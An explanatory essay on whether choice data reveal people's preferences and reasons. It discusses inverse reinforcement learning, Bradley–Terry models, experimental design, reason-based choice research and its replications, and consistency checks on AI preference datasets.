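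| Steak, frog's legs | Steak | Steak, chicken, frog's legs | Steak, chicken, frog's legs |
| Chicken, frog's legs | Chicken | Steak, chicken, frog's legs | Steak, chicken, frog's legs |
| All three | Steak | Steak, chicken, frog's legs | Steak, chicken, frog's legs |

The second explanation comes from the proof, with chicken as *b*. In this explanation, he likes frog's legs best exactly when he can't order them, which is consistent with all his choices.

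There are 24 possible ways to choose from these four menus. A single ranking explains six of them, and two rankings explain all 24, so learning that two rationales explain someone's choices among three dishes tells us nothing about him. The number of rationales is more informative when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues prove that almost all possible patterns then need the full *N* − 1, so a pattern that needs only a few is unusual and suggests some structure. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies people who combine several aims in each choice, and finds that, under an extra assumption, at most five "reasons" are generally needed for every "mistake".

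But the smallest set of rationales may not include the person's reason. Amartya Sen suggested that an item on a menu can carry information about the others. Frog's legs might be a sign of a good kitchen, so the diner may have wanted a good dinner all along and ordered steak only at restaurants likely to cook it well. Sen also described someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Explaining that habit for 1,000 slices takes ten rankings, while a single sentence, "she likes cake but doesn't want to look greedy", also explains it. Kalai and colleagues agree that an analyst who knows about such a worry should use it, and they offer their method mainly for cases where the analyst knows only the choices.

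### People do read one another's aims

People constantly judge one another's wants and weaknesses, and they often agree, which would be hard to explain if behaviour were as uninformative as all this suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption, that people don't usually plan for what they dread, would be enough to reject the mirror-image account of the man with the alarm clock.

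This is a good reason to think that usable assumptions exist, but agreement doesn't show that they are true. The paper cites a 1984 study by Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also learn about their friends' aims by talking to them, but the theorem also applies to what they say. When the man says that he wants to get up, that is one more piece of behaviour, and some planner will produce it whatever he wants. His statement helps only if we assume something about how what he says relates to what he wants.

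### Learning the mistakes where the goal is known

Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how people plan. If an analyst knows what someone wants in some tasks, he can identify her mistakes there and correct for the same mistakes in other tasks. They tested this on simulated choosers moving around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some choosers planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how each chooser planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

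| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learn both together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The bottom row is what Armstrong and Mindermann would predict. Without a starting assumption about the planner, the method recovered almost nothing of use.

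Shah and colleagues were cautious about their success, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. When they replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect rationality, the score for the perfect chooser rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. The exact calculation also did better for all five biased choosers without noise, even though its assumption was false for them. But it could fail badly when choices were noisy. It scored 8.7% for the chooser whose only fault was noise, while the learned planner scored 91.4%.

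The scores are also weaker evidence of what people want than they seem. A method can score well by finding the best square on the grid, even if it gets the other rewards wrong. The approach also assumes that a person makes the same kinds of mistake in similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. Above all, someone has to know the goal in the training tasks. A father playing chess with his six-year-old, for example, may not want to win. An analyst who assumed that he did would take his deliberate blunders for honest mistakes, learn the wrong planner, and carry the error into every other task.

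### A narrower standard

Another reply is that a method need not work for every conceivable planner. One of the NIPS referees pointed out that existing methods, which favour some reward functions over others, perform well enough even though they may not find the true one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how researchers inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The researchers could assume that drivers were trying to reach their destinations. The better routes show that the predictions were good, but they don't show why the drivers chose as they did.

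An analyst can even work out the wants and the degree of rationality together if the set of possible planners is narrow enough. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) does this for competitive games in which the players depart from perfect rationality only through noise in their choices. In Bradley–Terry terms, a lead of 1 point with one unit of noise gives the same probability, 0.73, as a lead of 2 points with two units, so the analyst first has to fix the overall size of the rewards. After that, the solution is unique as long as the features of the game vary enough to separate their weights and the players aren't choosing completely at random. This assumes that people's mistakes differ only in amount, which rules out the graduate student's kind of mistake.

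Any such assumption will be partly wrong about real people. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether a slightly wrong model of the chooser leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a very wrong one. They cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) also reports that irrationality can help an analyst who understands it. In one example, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she values more. An optimist risks the hole to reach the reward she prefers. An analyst can infer her preference from the direction she takes, but only if he already knows that she is an optimist.

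## The case for: assumptions and well-designed choices can identify criteria

It was hard to tell whether the woman looking for a flat cared about size or light, but only because every larger flat on her list was also brighter, by the same amount. An estate agent could find out by asking her to choose between a large, dark flat and a small, bright one. Optimists about choice data start from this ability to design the choices. They add that an analyst who can't design them may still have good grounds for assuming something about how people decide.

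### Separating size from light

Her choices so far show that her two weights add up to 1. In the new pair, one flat is one unit larger and one unit darker than the other, so its lead is the weight on size minus the weight on light. If she picks it 73% of the time, the lead is 1, and she must care only about size. If she picks it 27% of the time, she cares only about light. If she picks it 95% of the time, the lead is 3 and the weights are 2 and −1, so she dislikes light. Showing her this one extra kind of pair often enough separates all the explanations that fitted her earlier choices equally well.

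Market researchers do this systematically in conjoint analysis. They describe invented products by a few attributes, such as price, size and brand, and vary the attributes independently, so that a large flat is as likely to be dark as bright. Two attributes with two levels each give four combinations, but ten give 1,024, so researchers usually show a selected fraction of them and accept that they will miss some interactions between attributes.

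The attributes of real flats tend to go together. Suppose that in the pairs she sees, the differences in size and light have a correlation of 0.95 instead of matching exactly. Unlimited data would now fix both weights, but an analyst with limited data pays heavily. In a linear model with two attributes, a correlation of ρ multiplies the sampling variance of each weight, which measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to the next, by 1/(1 − ρ²):

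$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.95^2} = \frac{1}{0.0975} \approx 10.3$$

The analyst would need about ten times as many choices to match the precision of an uncorrelated design. At a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 1.3, and at 0.99 it is about 50.

The correlation makes only some of the estimates worse, so the problem is easy to miss. It roughly halves the variance of the estimated sum of the two weights but multiplies the variance of their estimated difference by 20. Her choices among ordinary flats depend mostly on the sum, so the analyst will predict them very well. He will discover how poorly he knows the difference only when a large, dark flat comes on the market.

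Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a more general result for the Bradley–Terry model. They define a dataset's connectivity, which is low if two scoring rules could differ a lot on the options that matter but hardly at all on the pairs people compared. In the linear case, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is roughly the amount of variation in the direction where the data vary least. For two attributes on the same scale, connectivity is proportional to 1 minus their correlation. A correlation of 0.95 therefore cuts it to a twentieth of what it would be with no correlation, and makes their upper limit on the error in score differences 20 times as large.

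They also measured connectivity in real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on SHP got 78% of the test pairs right, and the one trained on HH-RLHF got 74%. HH-RLHF had less than a quarter of SHP's connectivity to the test data. But PKU-SafeRLHF had by far the lowest connectivity, and the model trained on it still did slightly better than the HH-RLHF model. With only four datasets, this is modest evidence that the choice of comparisons matters in practice.

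A good design also offers difficult choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of picking the first option. This product is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.02 for one where the person picks the same option 98% of the time. But to find the difficult pairs, the analyst must already know roughly what the person wants, so it helps to choose each question based on their earlier answers.

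### Rebuilding the maze

Amin and Singh apply this idea to an animal's whole environment. In the most favourable case they consider, the experimenter can make any move lead to any square of the mouse's maze. Two kinds of test then recover the reward of every square, except for the unit and zero point of the reward scale.

The first kind finds the best and worst squares. The experimenter pairs up the squares and gives the mouse two moves in each square, one that keeps it there and one that takes it to the partner square. If the mouse stays, it likes that square at least as much as the partner. One experiment can test every pair at once and halve the number of candidates, so four experiments find the best square in a maze of 16, and four more find the worst.

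The second kind places every other square on a scale from the worst, at 0, to the best, at 1. In each square, the mouse can stay or take a gamble that sends it permanently to either the worst square or the best. If the mouse takes a gamble with even chances, its square is worth at most 0.5, and the experimenter next offers a 25% chance of the best square. If it stays, the next gamble offers a 75% chance. Each round halves the range of possible values, so ten rounds place every square to within about a thousandth. For 16 squares, that makes 18 experiments in all, and doubling the number of squares adds only two.

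This result is striking given how little a single maze reveals, but it requires that the mouse always act optimally and that the experimenter know what it would do in every square. One mistake by the mouse would send the search into the wrong half of the range, where it would stay unless the experimenter repeated the test. The procedure also doesn't rule out a mouse that reliably plans to bring about what it dreads.

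Amin and Singh think it unrealistic to expect so much control over the environment, so they also consider an experimenter who can only put up and take down walls. Their procedure picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, however the mouse responds, then repeats this with the rest. They prove that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan. In one example, the mouse heads for its second-favourite square when that is at most 4 steps away and its favourite is at least 11, which shows that it cares about both and gives some idea of how much.

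Amin and Singh tested the procedure on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points. They found that choosing further mazes by their rule identified the rewards effectively.

### Which properties motivate a person

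Both methods so far recover numbers. Dietrich and List offer a theory of choice that deals with reasons directly and doesn't require them to combine by addition. In their theory, a reason is a property that some options have, such as a health plan being available to everyone. At any time, some of these properties motivate the person. A "weighing relation" ranks the possible combinations of properties, and she prefers the option whose motivating properties form the higher-ranked combination.

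The theory rests on two axioms. The first is that a person is indifferent between two options if they have exactly the same motivating properties. The second is that her preference between two options stays the same when a new property begins to motivate her but neither option has it. For example, someone who starts to care about Bordeaux at dinner should not change her mind about two restaurants that serve no wine. Dietrich and List prove that a person satisfies both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation accounts for all her preferences, through every change in what motivates her.

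They consider a diner who does change his mind, and now prefers an organic vegan restaurant without alcohol to McDonald's. They say a second property, such as sophisticated food, must have begun to motivate him along with the wine. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the axiom hard to refute, since an analyst can always attribute a surprising change to a property he hadn't listed.

An analyst can use the first axiom to work out what evidence is needed. Suppose a voter prefers a cheap universal health plan to a cheap restricted one, and the plans differ in no other way that could motivate her. Then availability to everyone must motivate her, because otherwise she would be indifferent. If she is indifferent between cheap and expensive universal plans, cost does not affect that choice. It might still matter to her when neither plan is universal, so the analyst should also check whether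 she prefers a cheap restricted plan to an expensive one.

To be thorough, he needs an option for every possible combination of properties, with no other motivating properties attached. Dietrich and List call this condition weak independence and illustrate it with a market that offers only three cars:

| Car | Fast | Big | Environmentally friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Hummer | Yes | Yes | No |
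| Sports Beetle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Family Hybrid | No | Yes | Yes |

A buyer's preferences among these cars can satisfy both axioms even if her weighing relation is circular, ranking speed alone above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. If the market also offered a car with each property on its own and a car with none, her preferences when all three properties motivated her would have to rank the single properties consistently. Without those cars, her choices don't determine how she ranks all three properties.

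Some properties always occur together, like the trees and the quiet in the only park on the woman's way home. The basic version of the theory treats two such properties as the same reason, because it defines a reason as the set of options that have a given property.

### Reasoning backwards from a choice

An analyst who can't control which options people are offered can still work backwards from their choices, using a model of how people decide. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, illustrate this with Alice, who orders a boxed lunch containing an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she may well like eggplant, but if it was also the only box with a cookie, perhaps she just wanted the cookie.

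Their model assumes that each item has a utility for Alice, that the utilities in a box add up, and that she picks a box with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula extended to several options. Bayes's rule then converts what the analyst believed about her utilities beforehand into what he should believe after seeing her choice. In a simplified example, every sweet is worth either 1 or 2, and the analyst starts with a 40% probability that sweet X is worth 2:

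| The person picks | Instead of | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 40% |
| A and X | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | Either A or B | 56% |

We learn nothing about X from the first choice, because both bags contain it, and we learn the most from the last, because X outweighed two rivals without A.

Jern and colleagues asked 85 students to put 47 such choices in order. Half the students ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked sweet X. The others saw choices between sets of electric shocks and ranked them by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. The model's order had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average order for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. A version that ignored how likely each choice would have been anyway had correlations of −0.51 and −0.28. The researchers also predicted the students' order from ten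 features of each choice, such as the number of sweets the person passed up. That method had average correlations of 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks on choices that weren't used to fit it.

These results are impressive, but the students judged the choices of imaginary people, who had no true liking for X that the students or the model could get right or wrong. The experiment shows that people interpret choices much as the model does, which helps to explain why they agree about one another's aims. They may still misinterpret real choices because, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out, real choosers often have false beliefs and plan badly.

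The experiment also shows that a good fit can reveal little about the exact process. When Jern and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a similar one based on the normal distribution, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.90. The students' answers supported the general idea of working backwards but barely distinguished between the two formulas.

### A two-stage model of kidney decisions

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) tried to model the process behind people's choices. They used two studies in which people read descriptions of two patients and decided which should get a kidney. In earlier interviews about such decisions, people had described shortcuts, such as considering whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.

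The model has two stages to allow for this. It first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or turning a number into a yes or no, and how it edits one feature can depend on another. It then adds up the edited values for each patient and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between the totals. The researchers fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's choices and tested it on the other 30%. They also simulated five choosers who followed known rules.

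| Model | Study of 15 people | Study of 40 people | Simulated choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

Logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight and allows no editing. For the real participants, the two-stage model beat it by at most one percentage point, far less than the standard deviations of five or six points that Cousins and colleagues report.

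The two models can still give very different accounts of the same person. In both models of one participant's choices, dependents and alcohol mattered most and past crimes hardly mattered. In the two-stage model, going from no dependents to one also counted for much more than going from one to two, and extra years of life counted only for patients without dependents. This model predicted 78% of his test choices, against 76% for logistic regression. If he does decide this way, logistic regression left out a good part of his reasoning but was only two percentage points less accurate. Otherwise, the two-stage model includes rules he never used, and the accuracy figures would give little sign of the error.

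The simulated choosers are a better test, because the researchers wrote the rules they follow. One chooser gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each who had waited more than six years, then added random noise to the difference between the patients' totals. The two-stage model recovered both the jump at one dependent and the jump after six years of waiting from this chooser's decisions. Neither was easy to see in the logistic regression or the decision tree. Choices alone can therefore reveal a chooser's rule in some detail, provided it is the kind of rule the model allows.

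Cousins and colleagues derive their model from axioms about choice, and how much the model can reveal about a person depends on which axioms we accept. If we assume only that the order of the options makes no difference, every possible pattern of choices among a countable set of options fits a basic two-stage form. The proof gives each option a different power of 2, so the difference between two options identifies the pair. For example, 8 and 2 are the only powers of 2 that differ by 6. The second stage can then look up the right answer for each pair. Because this form fits any pattern of choices, it reveals nothing about the person, like the planner that ignores rewards.

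The further axioms rule out such tricks. One requires that the probability of choosing A over C follow from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. Cousins and colleagues say their axioms describe how people would ideally decide, and acknowledge that real decisions sometimes violate them. They leave open whether a model built on the axioms captures the process people use or an idealised version of it.

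### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

An analyst can check some assumptions against the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A scores 2 higher than C, and the person should pick A over C 88% of the time. If she picks A only 60% of the time, the model is wrong.

Someone with good reasons for her choices can fail this test badly. Dietrich and List describe how this could happen with the three cars if the pair on offer changes which properties motivate the buyer. Suppose she considers only the properties on which the two cars differ. She picks the Hummer over the Beetle because she puts size before the environment, the Beetle over the Hybrid because she puts speed before size, and the Hybrid over the Hummer because she puts the environment before speed. If she makes each of these choices 73% of the time and sees the three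 pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three cars the same score. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and the scores carry no information about her reasons.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases, with enough data, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. Two analysts who showed her the same cars in different proportions would therefore report different tastes. If ten of every twelve comparisons are between the Hummer and the Beetle, the best fit gives the Hummer a 70% chance of being chosen from that pair, which is nearly right. But it gives the Beetle only a 40% chance against the Hybrid, when she picks the Beetle 73% of the time.

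More data won't correct a wrong assumption about how people choose. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues compared choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model with choices that broke it, arranged so that the best-fitting scores were the same for both. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best fit in both cases, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the choices that followed the model and 6.6 points for those that broke it. An analyst who saw the scores settle as the data grew might easily conclude that they showed what people valued, even if the choices broke the model.

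Their results also give chatbot developers a condition to check. The Bradley–Terry model holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among the winners and its frequency among the losers. If someone produced each winning answer by editing the losing one, the two are not independent, and the model may not fit.

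### Properties that nobody recorded

When a property is missing from the data, an analyst can mistakenly attribute its effect to a correlated property. Suppose a woman choosing among real flats cares only about quiet, with a weight of 1. Brighter flats are often higher up, and each extra unit of light comes with 0.8 units of extra quiet on average. An analyst who recorded light but not noise, and fitted a linear model, would find a weight of about 0.8 on light. He would predict her choices fairly well as long as brighter flats were still quieter, but his predictions would get worse if, for example, a nightclub opened under the brightest ones.

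If quiet were unrelated to the recorded properties, it would only make her choices look less predictable. Jern and colleagues include randomness in their model partly to account for hidden factors, such as calories or a wish for variety when someone chooses between sweets. Someone with clear but unrecorded reasons can therefore look like someone who often chooses at random.

Conjoint analysis avoids part of this problem, because the researcher invents the flats and can vary light independently of size. But he can't control what she infers from the descriptions. If they don't mention noise, she may assume that the bright flats are on the upper floors and therefore quiet, much as Luce and Raiffa's diner may have taken frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen.

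## The view that preferences are formed by looking for reasons

Many psychologists doubt that the woman looking for a flat always gives size and light definite weights before she chooses. Optimists and pessimists about choice data both assume that these weights exist, and disagree about whether an analyst can work them out. When she has to choose between a large, dark flat and a small, bright one, she may look for a reason that favours one of them, and the reason she finds may depend on how the estate agent puts the question. In that case there may be no fixed criteria to recover.

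### Choosing what is easiest to justify

In *Reason-based choice* (1993), Shafir, Simonson and Tversky proposed that people often look for and construct reasons when they have to choose, partly to resolve the conflict between the options and partly to justify the decision to themselves and others. Someone choosing between more light and more space could settle the conflict by working out how much space the extra light was worth, if she had fixed weights for the two. Urminsky and Kivetz doubt that people can easily do this when their goals are incompatible, as taste and health often are. They think people rely instead on justifications from outside the trade-off.

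An option that nobody wants can provide a reason to choose another. Suppose the agent adds a third flat, as dark as the large one and slightly smaller. She would never take it, and it doesn't help her decide how much space to give up for light. But she can now say that the large flat is clearly better than another on the list. AcaWiki's *Choice Based on Reasons*, a summary of a 1989 paper by Simonson, reports that adding such an option made the better one easier to justify, and that the effect was stronger among people who expected others to evaluate them. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula extended to several options, fixed weights can't explain this effect, because a new flat can only take choices away from the others.

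### Awarding and denying custody

In a well-known study from 1993, Shafir asked 170 people to imagine serving on the jury in a custody case after a messy divorce. They had only these facts about the parents:

| Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|
| Average income | Above-average income |
| Average health | Minor health problems |
| Average working hours | Lots of work-related travel |
| Reasonable rapport with the child | Very close relationship with the child |
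| Relatively stable social life | Extremely active social life |

Some people decided which parent should get sole custody, and 64% awarded it to Parent B. The others decided which parent to deny custody, and 55% denied it to B.

Denying custody to one parent means awarding it to the other, so both groups faced the same decision. If the researcher assigns people to the two questions at random, the percentage who award custody to B and the percentage who deny it to B should add up to 100%, whatever weights each person has. Here 64% awarded custody to B and 55% denied it to B, which adds up to 119%. In a Bradley–Terry model, B's score would have to be about 0.58 above A's to fit the awards, but 0.20 below A's to fit the denials.

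Shafir proposed that people give more weight to strengths when they choose an option and to weaknesses when they reject one, which he called compatibility. Parent B's close relationship with the child is a good reason to award custody, and B's frequent work travel is a good reason to deny it, while Parent A offers little reason for either.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, gave the custody problem to 7,901 people and got a total of 93%. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two showed the original effect, two showed the opposite, and four, including the custody problem, showed no effect.

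In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied that people now see the parents differently. When they asked people in 2022 to rate each attribute from −5 to 5, Parent A's "average working hours" scored about 2 and "relatively stable social life" 2.6, though both had been neutral in the original pilot tests. They wrote two new versions of the problem with updated attributes, and both produced totals well above 100%.

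| Version of the custody problem | People | Award to B | Deny to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1993 | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Same descriptions, 2018 | 7,901 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93% |
| Same descriptions, 2021 | 1,026 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% |
| New descriptions, first version | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| New descriptions, second version | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119% |

The reply is plausible but hard to check because the original ratings no longer exist. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, still count only two of the eight problems as successfully replicated.

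A total above 100% is also weaker evidence than it looks. If everyone in the "deny" group of the first new version had answered at random, half would have denied custody to B, and the total would still have been 121%. But random answers would be unlikely to produce the 57% majority, among 280 people, for denying custody to B. Misreading can't easily explain that majority either, since about two-thirds of the group would have had to mistake "deny" for "award". The majorities in the original and in the second new version are too small to rule out an even split. The best evidence that people's relative weights change with the question is therefore a single result from 2024.

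### Paying to wait for an exam result

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, described another way a decision can depend on having a reason. They asked students to imagine they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer expired the next day, but for a non-refundable $5 they could keep it open for one more day. One group imagined they had passed and another that they had failed. The third group would learn their result before the offer expired only if they paid the $5 to extend it.

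| | Passed | Failed | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the holiday | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Don't buy it | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to wait | 30% | 31% | 61% |

Students made almost the same choices whether they knew they had passed or knew they had failed, but twice as many were willing to pay to wait when they didn't know the result. This seems to violate Savage's sure-thing principle, a basic rule of decision theory, which says that someone who would buy the holiday after either passing or failing should buy it without waiting to find out.

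Tversky and Shafir argue that the students had different reasons in the two cases. After passing, the holiday would be a reward, and after failing, it would be a consolation. A student who didn't know her result couldn't yet use either reason, so she put off the decision. The first two columns show that students who passed and students who failed made nearly the same choices, so their choices alone wouldn't reveal which holidays were rewards and which were consolations.

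However, the three groups were made up of different people. Some students might have wanted the holiday only if they passed and others only if they failed, so waiting would have made sense for them. But Tversky and Shafir report that people follow the sure-thing principle once they are made aware of what they would prefer after each outcome. *Paying For Confidence* suggests that students may simply have been confused. Their reasons for going depended on the exam result, so they may have wrongly expected their choice to depend on it too. If so, they had a settled preference for the holiday but failed to notice it.

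The holiday result has replicated better than the custody result. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the study, by Ziano and colleagues in 2021. They found the same pattern for paying to know, with a somewhat larger effect than the original, but didn't find it in a second problem about gambles.

### Rating and choosing

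The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote about "the construction of preference" in 1995. According to *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), his view is that people build a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than revealing a complete ranking they already had.

Much of the evidence comes from asking for the same preference in two ways. In experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, people often chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second gamble. A common explanation is that people focus more on the sums they could win when they have to set a price.

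Suppose the safer gamble scores one unit higher on the chance of winning and one unit lower on the prize. It leads by 1 if chance has a weight of 2 and the prize a weight of 1, but trails by 1 if the weights are swapped. A person who chooses the safer gamble but puts a higher price on the other can't be using the same weights both times. Chandrashekar and colleagues mention similar reversals when people selected job candidates and when they predicted other people's academic performance.

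AI developers collect both ratings and comparisons. People may weigh length or politeness differently when they score one answer out of 100 than when they pick the better of two. If so, a reward model trained on scores will learn different weights from one trained on comparisons, even if the same people supplied both.

### Absent preferences in AI training data

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether people's responses express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

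| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement that the person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A fault in the process, such as a misunderstood task | Fix the task or screen the people |
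| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may not be firm | Use it for training |

They propose four tests of consistency to distinguish these. Researchers can ask the same question again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the options, or ask different questions about the same value. Someone who changes her answer when asked the identical question again probably had no attitude to report. If she changes it only when the question is reworded, she probably constructed her answer. None of the tests can detect a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else, because her answers will be consistent.

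Ghafouri and colleagues applied two of the tests to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbots' answers, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer to the same message scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

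PluriHarms asked people to rate how harmful requests were and compared the ratings for requests that meant the same thing in different words. About 17% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked them for their large differences. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They classed inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. But people in PRISM often score several chatbots' answers side by side, so someone could have given the same greeting 100 next to poor answers and 10 next to better ones.

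Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how inconsistency affects verdicts about harm. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median for consistency, and the more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five raters, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of requests. Panels this small let a few people change the majority.

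The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' mean ratings, although the paper describes them as the shift in the mean after filtering. The mean for everyone lies about midway between the two, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

Their measure of inconsistency for this analysis is also open to doubt. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as violence, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. Someone who rates every request about weapons 95 will seem consistent, while someone who rates a request for bomb-making instructions high and a question about the history of gunpowder low may seem inconsistent, even if she is applying a precise criterion. The lower average among "inconsistent" raters might partly reflect people who judge case by case, so filtering out these raters could remove some of the people with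 the clearest reasons.

### Shifting weights can still follow a rule

An analyst can learn how weights change with the question if the changes are regular and the question is recorded along with each answer. Dietrich and List's theory allows different properties to motivate a person in different contexts, and both main explanations of the custody study describe regular changes of this kind.

Compatibility is one of two explanations for the difference between choice and rejection. The other is accentuation, which Wedell proposed in 1997. Under accentuation, people feel a greater need to justify choosing than rejecting, so they give more weight to every difference between the options when they choose. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, favors accentuation. Accentuation predicts that when an option has many strengths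 and weaknesses, the percentage of people who choose it and the percentage who reject it will add up to more than 100% if the option is popular and less than 100% if it is unpopular.

Chandrashekar and colleagues' figures show how simple such a rule could be. In one problem, 85% of people chose a certain lottery and 33% rejected it, for a total of almost 119%. In Bradley–Terry terms, the lottery was 1.75 ahead when people chose and 0.69 ahead when they rejected. In another problem, 9% voted for a political candidate and 71% voted against, for a total of 80%. The candidate was 2.28 behind when people chose and 0.89 behind when they rejected. In both problems, the difference when people rejected was about 39% of the difference when they chose. For a second lottery, it was 53%. An analyst could account for all three problems fairly well with one set of weights and a single extra number that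 roughly halves them when people reject.

Accentuation can shrink an option's lead but can't reverse it, so it can't explain the first new custody problem, where most people chose B both when awarding custody and when denying it. That result needs something like compatibility. Even the shrinkage may only mean that people answer more carelessly when they have to reject an option, since halving every weight in the Bradley–Terry model has the same effect as doubling the noise.

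The analyst needs more data when more features of the context affect the choice. With five attributes and four yes-or-no features, there are 16 possible contexts, so estimating a separate set of weights for each requires 80 numbers. If each feature changes the weights by a fixed amount, 25 numbers are enough. The analyst also has to specify in advance which features count, because a rule that can fit any behaviour doesn't explain it.

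### Telling a rule from an absent preference

Suppose a woman picks the bright flat half the time. She may pick it on 90% of morning viewings and 10% of evening ones, or she may pick at random. If the analyst doesn't record the time of day, he can't tell which, because any two of her choices will agree half the time in either case. If he does record it, two morning choices will agree 82% of the time under the first explanation, and a morning and an evening choice will agree 18% of the time. If she picks at random, both figures will be 50%.

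Repeating the question in the same context is therefore a better test than repeating it in a different one. But even 50% agreement doesn't prove she has no preference, because she may have firm weights that happen to value the two flats equally. To check, the agent could replace the bright flat with an even brighter one. If she cares about light, she will pick it more often. If she still picks it half the time, light probably doesn't affect her choice in that context. Her choices may also depend on something nobody recorded, such as whether she slept well, which no number of repetitions at the same time of day would reveal.

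High agreement can also mislead, since she might always pick whichever flat comes first on the list. Swapping the order would expose that habit. The strongest evidence for a rule would be that it correctly predicts choices in contexts the analyst hadn't used to fit it. For example, he could learn how people's weights change between awarding and denying custody, then predict how those weights will change when the same people hire and fire.

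Even a rule that passes this test may not show which option someone prefers overall. A juror might reliably award custody to Parent B because of B's close relationship with the child, and just as reliably deny B custody because of B's travel. An analyst could then identify the reason for each decision, but not which parent the juror thought should have the child.

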